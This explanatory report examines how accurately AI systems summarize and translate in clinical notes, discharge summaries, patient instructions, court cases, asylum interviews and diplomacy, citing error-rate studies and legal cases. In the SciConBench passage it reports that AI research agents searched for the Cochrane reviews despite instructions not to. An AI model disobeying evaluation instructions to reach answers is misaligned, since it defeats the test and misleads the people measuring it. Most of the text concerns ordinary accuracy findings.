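Some of the biases are easy to reduce. Showing each pair in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did, exposes a judge's preference for one position. Using a judge from a different company than the model being judged reduces the risk that the judge favors its own style. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge rewrites by five models. One of these, GPT-5.4 nano, is a smaller model from the same company, and it had the lowest average rate of changed certainty. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the ranking, but a second judge from another company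 could rule it out. Asking about one claim and its source also leaves less room for taste than asking which summary is better.

Asking the judge how confident it is exposes only some of its mistakes. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. A hospital that had a person review only the verdicts below 90% confidence would miss most of the model's mistakes.

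### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that performs well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because distorted sentences are usually rarer in practice than in the test. Suppose that 2% of sentences are distorted, close to the share that contradicted the article in the browser summaries of news, and that a detector has 90% *sensitivity* (it flags 90% of distorted sentences) and 90% *specificity* (it passes 90% of faithful ones). In 1,000 sentences, it would flag 18 of the 20 distorted ones and 98 of the 980 faithful ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false alarms.

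Out of 10,000 sentences, 200 are distorted, and the detector flags 180 of them. The other 9,800 are faithful, but it flags 10% of those as well, which adds 980 false alarms. Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if $r$ is the share of distorted sentences,

$$P(\text{distorted}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times r}{\text{sensitivity}\times r+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-r)}.$$

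The same calculation shows what the error rates measured by Liu and colleagues would mean in practice. In their test, 35% of the responses were unfaithful. The table compares that test with a collection of 10,000 sentences, of which 2% are distorted, assuming that the rates for whole responses also hold for sentences.

| Detector | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms at 2% | Alarms per 10,000 sentences | Distortions missed, out of 200 |
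|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 64% | 6% | about 3,010 | 12 |
| Perplexity Decider | 92% | 30% | about 450 | 63 |

A detector can save a lot of work even when most of its alarms are false. With the 90% detector, a reviewer who checks the 1,160 flagged sentences finds 180 of the 200 distortions while reading less than an eighth of the text. This works well for a publisher with a review desk, but badly for a doctor who finds that five out of six warnings are groundless and starts ignoring them.

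Running a second detector on the 1,160 flagged sentences can reduce the false alarms. If it also had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, 260 sentences would remain flagged, of which 162 (62%) would be actual distortions. However, two LLM judges often make mistakes on the same sentences, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

A detector can also identify the sentences that need no review. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the saved web pages and asked it to pick out sentences that restate something explicit in the source. It cleared more than 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful, compared with about 14% of all sentences. A person could then concentrate on the rest. But clearing sentences one by one doesn't reveal omissions, so the reviewer of the embassy summary would still have to open the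 report to discover that the ministry had denied the story.

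## What happens when doctors and patients rely on AI renderings?

Hospitals now use AI to write up consultations, translate instructions for patients and summarize medical research. A mistake can lead someone to take the wrong drug or skip a test, so researchers who count these errors often also ask clinicians how much harm each one could do.

### Notes written from consultations

An *AI scribe* records a doctor's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

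In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations, using various prompts and procedures. Most of the notes came from the same small set of transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

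| | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the fault | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors among these | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported content is more likely than an omission to harm patients. That is true of any single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences. Fewer than half of the unsupported sentences were fabrications in the narrow sense. Another 30% were negations of something clinically relevant, as "no chest pain" would be in the note of a patient who had complained of it.

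The procedure used to write notes with GPT-4 greatly affected the number of major errors. When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, a set of 25 notes contained 25 major unsupported statements and 47 major omissions. With a structured prompt and no fact list, there were 4 major unsupported statements and 24 major omissions. A later version of that prompt, which asked for important negative findings and exact quantities, reduced these to 1 and 10.

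Notes from that last version had about 3.4 omissions each, counting minor ones, compared with 4 in human notes in an earlier study. This result is less impressive because the team had refined its prompts on the same consultations it used for the comparison. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company developing this kind of product. Clinicians whom the team asked to write notes included slightly more unsupported content than the model but omitted less.

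*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI scribe used in clinics at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had included something from the conversation by mistake or credited it to the wrong person.

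Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue. The physicians rated some familiar distortions as less serious. For example, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, and another turned a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine into "take for one month".

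The 11.5% isn't directly comparable to Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, because it counts whole notes instead of sentences. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged about 29 sentences, so 1.47% works out to one unsupported sentence for every two or three notes. The Davis physicians may also have missed some errors, since they judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

Among 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians had changed nothing in 143, or 14.9%. Many of these may have needed no changes, because two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problems. But a doctor who signs a draft becomes what Goffman called its principal, the person who answers for the words. The next doctor will read "start aspirin" as a colleague's decision. If the scribe wrote it in error, that may be only bad workmanship, but a doctor who signs without reading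 also falsely implies that they checked the note.

Human writers had a clearer advantage in a test by the Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written which. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks. The clinicians may also have had more time than a busy doctor would, so the test could overstate the advantage of ordinary human notes.

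### When the transcript is wrong

An AI scribe can make errors in the transcript, before it summarizes anything. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these fabrications, 38% were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence. Fabrications were more common for speakers with aphasia, whose speech tends to contain longer pauses.

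A note can be faithful to such a transcript and still misreport the consultation. Asgari and colleagues' method would not detect this, because their doctors compared the notes with transcripts rather than recordings.

Koenecke and colleagues made their transcripts in 2023, and OpenAI has since added an optional setting that skips long silences when Whisper's output looks invented. Other products still make mistakes. None of the six scribes tested in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes. In a Dutch heart clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an AI scribe recorded the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

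A doctor would probably catch both of those. The same clinic once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described an earlier cancer. That error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might have written. The clinic still values the scribe, which cut documentation time by about 30% per visit and let doctors look at their patients instead of the keyboard.

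### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what should happen next. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco without knowing whether a doctor or an LLM had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference, but the LLM's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctors' summaries.

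The average error was equally harmful in the LLM's and the doctors' summaries, scoring about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. As a whole, the LLM's summaries had a higher potential for harm, at 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors', though both figures are low. The reviewers found six errors in the LLM's summaries and five in the doctors' that could cause permanent harm. An overall quality rating can evidently hide a difference in accuracy, perhaps here because the LLM's summaries were also more concise and coherent.

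*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system, wrote the other. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' averaged 204. Raters found GPT-4o's summaries more concise but less complete, and the median total scores were the same. Both raters would have trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%.

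The raters noticed no fabrications, but they could not see the patients' records, so this is weak evidence that there were none. They could spot a fabrication only if it was implausible or conflicted with the other summary. Omissions were easier to notice. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of these lacked a plan for the patient's care, which is often what the next doctor most needs.

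According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than 15 years of research have found that ordinary discharge reports are often incomplete or late. For a family doctor, a slightly less complete summary that arrives on the day of discharge may be more useful than a better one that arrives after the patient's next appointment.

### Translated instructions

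*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately Microsoft's Azure AI Translator translated 34 real sets of discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. The tool is a dedicated translation model, not an LLM. The hospital's technology leaders had preferred it partly because they worried that an LLM would invent content.

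Professional translators graded translations by the software and by other professionals without knowing which was which. They divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. The table shows how often a translation contained an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections: software | Sections: professionals | Complete instructions: software | Complete instructions: professionals |
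|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Spanish results are encouraging, though 34 documents are too few to show whether the difference between 24% and 12% is real. In the other three languages, most families given an unreviewed machine translation would have received at least one potentially consequential error. The professionals also did surprisingly poorly, which suggests that the graders were strict, the original instructions were hard to translate, or both.

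One error in the study was in a plan for a child with asthma. The English instructions for the "yellow zone", when the child feels unwell, were to take rescue medicine along with the listed controller medicines to keep the symptoms from getting worse. The translation kept only "I do not feel good". A parent could recognize the yellow zone from this but not know to give the child any medicine, and might wait until the child needed emergency care. In another example, advice to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became advice to check a "test tube". A parent who did not understand might feed the child through a tube that had slipped out of place. Martos and colleagues do not specify whether the software or a professional made these two errors.

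*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM tools, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, with an older kind of tool, Google Translate. Each translated four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators gave ChatGPT-4 an average score of 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 did better than Google Translate. The translators found potentially harmful errors, often involving abbreviations, in Copilot's and Google Translate's translations, but none in ChatGPT-4's.

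That doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 was safe, because it produced only 12 translations. If one in five of its translations were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 12 would still be about 7%:

$$(1-0.2)^{12}\approx 0.07.$$

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, reports better results for Chinese than the Seattle study does. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, accuracy was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to the review *Beyond translation*, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

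Part of the disagreement over Chinese comes from the unit of measurement. If 90% of sentences are accurate and errors fall at random, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain an error. The rest may come from differences in software, documents and graders. The gap between languages is more consistent. An earlier study, reported by HealthDay (2024), found that machine translation was comparable to professional work in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

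### When the alternative is no translation

Comparing software with a professional translator often overstates what hospitals offer patients. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation usually takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home.

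Having a relative interpret a consultation is not safe either. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* describes research that found untrained interpreters, including family members, made errors with clinical consequences more often than professionals did. Qualifiers matter in speech too. If a patient describes "intermittent" pain and the doctor hears only "pain", or "constant" pain, the doctor may order the wrong tests.

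For a Spanish-speaking family that would otherwise get only English, a machine translation is probably a clear improvement. The case for translating into Somali by machine is much weaker, because a family that can't read the English at least knows it hasn't understood and can ask someone, while a family given a wrong instruction may follow it. The Somali translations in Seattle scored only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many readers would have noticed that something was wrong, but they couldn't have worked out the missing instruction.

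A hospital that knows how poor its Somali translations are and hands them out without a warning can't call the resulting misunderstanding an innocent error. It has misled the family about how far they can rely on the translation, whether or not the software intended anything.

### Summaries of medical evidence

Doctors also use AI to find out what research shows. Suppose a review concludes that "in adults with normal kidney function, 10 mg a day may slightly reduce pain over six weeks." A summary that reads "The drug reduces pain" omits four things that could change a prescription. Without the dose, a doctor might prescribe an amount whose side effects the trials never measured. Without the restriction to healthy kidneys, the doctor might give the drug to someone whose body clears it slowly, so it builds up. Without "may slightly", the drug might look better than an alternative with stronger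 evidence, and without "over six weeks", the doctor might continue it for years.

Peters and Chin-Yee's findings on overgeneralization make such losses a realistic concern. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. The main problem in all three models was a related one: they made claims that the trial record did not support.

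Human institutions also confuse people about risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall that the International Agency for Research on Cancer caused widespread alarm in 2015 when it classified processed meat as a carcinogen. The classification addressed whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people thought it measured how much processed meat raises the risk. An AI summary that reports "causes cancer" without the size of the increase could mislead readers in the same way.

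In practice, doctors often ask a question and let the system find the studies. Researchers at Princeton tested this with SciConBench, a set of about 9,100 questions paired with conclusions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts systematically collect and weigh the evidence on a treatment. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes the method. The researchers scored each AI answer for support and coverage, with the Cochrane conclusion as the standard. They call these scores precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), and combine them in an F1 score:

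$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A system with half of its facts supported that covered a quarter of Cochrane's would score 0.33. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337.

To get this result, the researchers had to block access to the Cochrane reviews and to pages that revealed their conclusions. In earlier runs, the AI agents had searched for the reviews despite instructions not to, and their scores fell when the researchers blocked access. Doctors have no reason to block these pages, so the low score mainly shows how well a system can do a reviewer's job from scratch. It doesn't directly measure faithfulness, because a system might accurately report the studies it found and still miss others that Cochrane included.

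The results for products in ordinary use are more relevant to doctors, because these products could open the reviews. OpenEvidence, which its maker markets to doctors for "high-stakes decisions", contradicted the Cochrane review at least once in 50.8% of its answers and covered only about half of the review's facts. Google AI Overview contradicted the review in 56.3% of its answers, and Google AI Mode in 59.0%.

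Some contradictions may be unimportant, and others may reflect trials published after the review. But a doctor who asks such a tool about a treatment will usually assume its conclusion matches the best available evidence. Because the correct answer was often already online, Jung suspects the tools fail when they weigh and combine studies.

### Rules on human review

In the United States, Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act and a related federal regulation require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when, as Martos and colleagues describe it, accuracy is essential, the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, or the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. It is hard to think of discharge instructions that meet none of these conditions. A doctor who doesn't know Somali therefore can't approve a Somali translation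 of them just because the English was correct.

Hospitals can't avoid the problem by using only English, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act requires federally funded institutions to give people with limited English meaningful access to care (Jue, 2026). Together, the two laws favor having software draft a translation and a professional correct it before the patient leaves. Martos and colleagues expect this to take less time as the software improves. Their results suggest that this approach could already work well for Spanish, but a Somali draft might need so much correction that translating from scratch would be faster.

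The translation rule does not cover notes and summaries that stay in one language. In Groningen, doctors who use the discharge tool in routine care have to review and edit its drafts. Mehri and colleagues consider the tool a documentation aid that does not qualify as a medical device under current European rules, so the doctor's review is an especially important safeguard. A consultation note is easier to review than a summary of research, because the doctor was present at the consultation. To check an answer from OpenEvidence, the doctor would have to read the Cochrane review or the trials behind it.

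## What happens when courts and asylum officials rely on AI renderings?

A court usually has to rely on what people said or wrote at the time, whereas a doctor who doubts a note can often ask the patient again. One word can decide whether a driver agreed to a search or whether a post was a threat. Lawyers and officials also compare a person's statements, so a difference between an asylum seeker's written statement and their interview can count against them even if the translation caused it.

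### Consent through Google Translate

One well-documented case is *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), decided by the US District Court for the District of Kansas. At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, a highway patrol trooper stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Believing Cruz-Zamora had consented to a search, the trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

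When American police search without a warrant because someone consented, they must be able to show that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The trooper testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* means to look for something, so the Spanish means "Can I look for the car?" The same software translated it back into English as "Can I find the car". Back-translation exposed the error, but the trooper had no particular reason to try it, because most of Cruz-Zamora's answers had seemed to fit his questions.

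Two professional interpreters explained the problem to the court. One of them counted nine times during the stop that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. He was plainly confused just before the supposed consent. The trooper then typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora answered "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." The patrol car's camera had recorded the voices, but nobody had a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could not establish what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

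Prosecutors argued that the trooper had at least relied on the software in good faith. A federal court in Texas had accepted this argument in 2017 in a very similar case, *Salas Antuna*, but the officer there had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. The Kansas judge rejected the argument and excluded the drugs from evidence. In his view, an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options were available.

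A Pennsylvania court reached the same result over a traffic stop in December 2018, and an appeals court upheld its decision in 2021. According to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), Google Translate left some of the driver's answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about "a bear for the girl." The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them.

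Both cases involved older software. A current LLM, given the context that a police officer is speaking, would be more likely to use *registrar*, the usual Spanish verb for such a search. But if nobody keeps the typed question and its translation, a court still cannot check what the driver agreed to.

### A greeting mistaken for a threat

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. The Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and later released him.

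Most of these details come from the newspaper *Haaretz*. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release. The *Haaretz* article, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, adds that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

The context made this mistranslation more believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before, though context often helps a reader notice a bad translation. An officer who could read Arabic would have seen the mistake in seconds. Facebook apologized for the error.

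### When two statements don't match

Asylum seekers often have few documents to prove what happened to them, so officials test whether their accounts are consistent. In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), Andrew Deck describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose claim an American court rejected because her written application did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the application seemed to say that others were with her. A translator who later checked the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

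Some languages make this kind of mismatch more likely. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Spulak (2025) notes in *Machine Translation*, a guide for American state courts, that software often guesses the gender from stereotypes. Suppose a Turkish statement mentions a police officer who warned the claimant, and the software writes "he". If the claimant later tells an interviewer that the officer was a woman, the two accounts conflict in English, though they don't in Turkish.

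Spulak also points out that there is little data on how reliable machine translation is for legal texts. In one of the few studies the guide cites, ChatGPT translated legal documents into Arabic. The translations used imprecise legal terms and handled long sentences poorly, which left it unclear who was responsible for what.

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) quotes at length from a British appeal, decided on October 5, 2026, in which an Arabic text was at issue. A man was appealing the refusal of his protection claim, and a witness known as YR had written a supporting letter. It described the man as one of the "distinguished" members of the Muslim Brotherhood and said YR knew him from political activity in Egypt. YR first told the judge that someone had helped with the letter and that his daughter had translated it.

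The judge then noticed an odd sentence at the end of the letter, an offer to put it into affidavit format or make the wording more neutral, which closed with "let me know and I can adjust it". Asked about this, YR explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter. YR had also not provided a witness statement with a Statement of Truth, a signed declaration that the contents are true.

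Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because AI had translated it. The objection to YR's evidence was that it went beyond what the appellant himself had described, and a translation error could have that effect. If the Arabic had called him an "active" member, for example, the translation's "distinguished" would have made him sound more important than YR intended. There is no sign that this happened, and the daughter's comparison makes it less likely. But a judge who reads no Arabic would have had no clue to such a change in meaning, whereas the stray sentence stood out because it made no sense in a witness's letter.

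Stray chatbot text is not proof of dishonesty either. In guidance from October 2026, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the tribunal in YR's case, warned that AI-generated documents could pose an "existential threat" to the appeals system. It had seen convincing bank statements and birth certificates that turned out to be fake. But *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that the tribunal also said suspected AI use alone does not indicate fraud.

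### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Officials who decide asylum claims in Britain now use AI to summarize interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, introduced the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

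The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes an earlier pilot. Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts. A sample of their decisions passed quality checks about as often as decisions made without summaries, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

However, the pilot gives little idea of what a bad summary would do, because specialists read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them. Even then, 23% of survey respondents (only about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

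In live use, specialists check only a small sample of the AI summaries of asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) compiles the results from official disclosures.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, or roughly 0.3% |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Poor factual consistency, or not useful for getting an overview of the case |

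The 0.3% is an estimate based on the Home Office's caseload, since it has not published the number of summaries. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 16% and 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, as Open Rights Group points out. But the grounds for failure have also changed, so the tool may not have become worse.

The new grounds are also more lenient about omissions. Illingworth found that checkers score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low score on this alone. The 22% may therefore understate how many summaries lack something a caseworker needed. The experiments with financial filings suggest that such omissions can change decisions.

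The government responds that the summary doesn't replace the transcript. In an April 2026 exchange published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris described the tool as an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim. If they also read the whole transcript, they can catch the summary's errors. Illingworth objects that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the original. That is slightly overstated, because people read faster when they already know what a document is about. But the pilot did not measure how carefully caseworkers read, and its summaries had no references to help them find the relevant passage.

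Asylum decision makers' working conditions don't encourage careful checking. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that inspectors found that managers focused on productivity, training had been shortened, and annual turnover among decision makers was 42.2%.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group argues that denying people the chance to correct an inaccurate summary of their own data may breach data protection law. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but showing claimants the summary would be an easy way to find omissions, even if the law doesn't require it.

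### Summaries of judgments

It is easy to misattribute claims in a judgment because the judge usually sets out each side's arguments and other courts' decisions before reaching a conclusion, often in very similar language. In the Kansas decision, the claim that it was reasonable to rely on Google Translate was the prosecutors' argument and the Texas court's view in *Salas Antuna*. A summary that reads "The court held that relying on Google Translate was reasonable" would attribute to the judge an argument he rejected.

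The summary "Police may not use Google Translate" would overgeneralize the ruling. The judge ruled on consent to a search and accepted that the software might be good enough for basic questions. A police department that relied on this summary might ban a use that the judge had no objection to.

Researchers have found the first kind of error in commercial products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33% of answers were hallucinations, meaning that they were wrong or cited a source that did not support them. Some answers confused a litigant's argument with the court's decision. The tools date from 2024 and had to find the cases as well as describe them, so these rates don't show how often a current model would misreport a judgment that a lawyer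 uploads.

Judges use such tools too. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests that AI may help summarize large bodies of text but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can produce case outlines and summaries. Summarizing is harder to separate from analysis than the guidance implies, because a model has to work out which statements in a judgment are the court's own before it can summarize the judgment correctly.

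### Who vouches for a translation?

Courts traditionally hold a person responsible for a translation. The US Federal Rules of Evidence require an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that they will translate truly. US immigration courts require the translator of each document to certify that they are competent in the language and that the translation is accurate to the best of their ability. Software can't take an oath, and a lawyer can't cross-examine it about why it used a particular word. If someone who can't read Pashto signs the certificate for a ChatGPT translation from Pashto, their claim of competence is false even if the translation is accurate.

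Recent guidance therefore keeps a human translator involved. Spulak advises state courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom. Elsewhere, court staff may use it for brief exchanges, such as directions to the restroom, and for drafts of forms or transcripts that a professional legal translator then reviews. Staff should get people's informed consent before using it with them in person, and people should have a way to complain about errors. Courts should also keep the inputs and outputs, which would have supplied the evidence missing in Kansas.

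These are recommendations, but federal bodies have taken a similar position. Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the state's judicial authorities, cites a December 2025 federal purchasing guide and a May 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, both of which call for human review. California already requires court staff and judges to verify what generative AI produces for them, and the advocates ask for equivalent safeguards for all machine translation.

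In Britain, the lawyers who file a document are responsible for it. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* quotes the October 2025 guidance for judges, under which legal representatives must ensure that everything they put before a court is accurate. The Upper Tribunal applied the same principle to invented case citations. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports the tribunal's view that it hardly matters whether a trainee or ChatGPT inserted the error, because the qualified lawyer should have checked. A solicitor can find a stray chatbot sentence by reading the letter, but needs someone who knows Arabic to check a translation from Arabic.

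The person responsible for an error isn't necessarily the one who suffers from it. In the Kansas case, prosecutors had to prove consent, so uncertainty about the translation helped the driver. Asylum seekers generally have to prove their own claims, so similar uncertainty can hurt them.

### When no interpreter is available

Strict rules on machine translation don't produce more interpreters. Language Access Advocates describe an eviction case in Los Angeles in which the judge refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter. The tenant found out what had happened only when the interpreter arrived after the hearing. An office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to complete them with Google Translate.

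Cost is another pressure. The Irish Courts Service is considering AI translators to reduce the about €4 million a year it spends on translation and interpreting (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*).

From about 2020, at least 32 county courts in California used a translation app at counters and self-help centers without checking it enough before introducing it. The app turned DUI (driving under the influence) into IUD (a contraceptive device) and once produced "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". Advocates chose these examples, which therefore don't show how often the app was wrong, but court staff had also reported that it misheard people and mistranslated legal terms.

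Newer models and human review produce better results. Arizona Courts (2025) compared an LLM with Microsoft's Azure translation software on Spanish texts, using a five-point scale on which 4 meant "very close" to a reference translation. The LLM averaged 3.85 and Azure 3.58. A certified translator who did not know which system produced each text also preferred the LLM, giving it 3.75. Such scores suggest that the output is a useful draft but still needs correction.

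The court in Orange County, California, works this way. It adapted a commercial product to legal terminology in Spanish and Vietnamese, and certified translators review the output. The State Justice Institute reports that this improved accuracy, cut costs and sped up cases, but these are the court's own conclusions. Both languages have many speakers in the county, so the approach may be harder to copy for Dari.

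Machine drafts are probably easiest to justify for standard forms and instructions. A court needs only one correct Dari version of its restraining-order forms to serve every Dari speaker who comes to the counter. A professional has to review that version once and again whenever the form changes, which is affordable even for a rare language. But claimants' answers on the form differ, so someone who knows the language still has to check each translation.

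## What happens when diplomats, officials and intelligence analysts rely on AI renderings?

Diplomats sometimes want a text that two governments can read differently. They call this *constructive ambiguity*. A vague sentence can let rivals sign an agreement they could not have reached in plain words, or let a government back down later without admitting it. The vagueness is part of what the source means, so a translation or summary that removes it is easier to understand but less faithful.

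Suppose the ministry in the embassy report announces that it "does not rule out a later date" for the vote. An LLM asked for a clear one-line summary might write "The ministry is considering a delay," which the ministry took care not to say. An ambassador who relied on the summary might ask the minister about a plan that doesn't exist.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242 after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw its forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which leaves open whether it has to leave all of them. British and American negotiators later said they had left out "the" on purpose. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers would take to mean "from the occupied territories", and governments have argued about the difference ever since. A model translating the French into English would probably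 supply "the", because that is the ordinary translation, and readers would have no sign that this wording favours one side of the dispute.

### A disputed word from 1945

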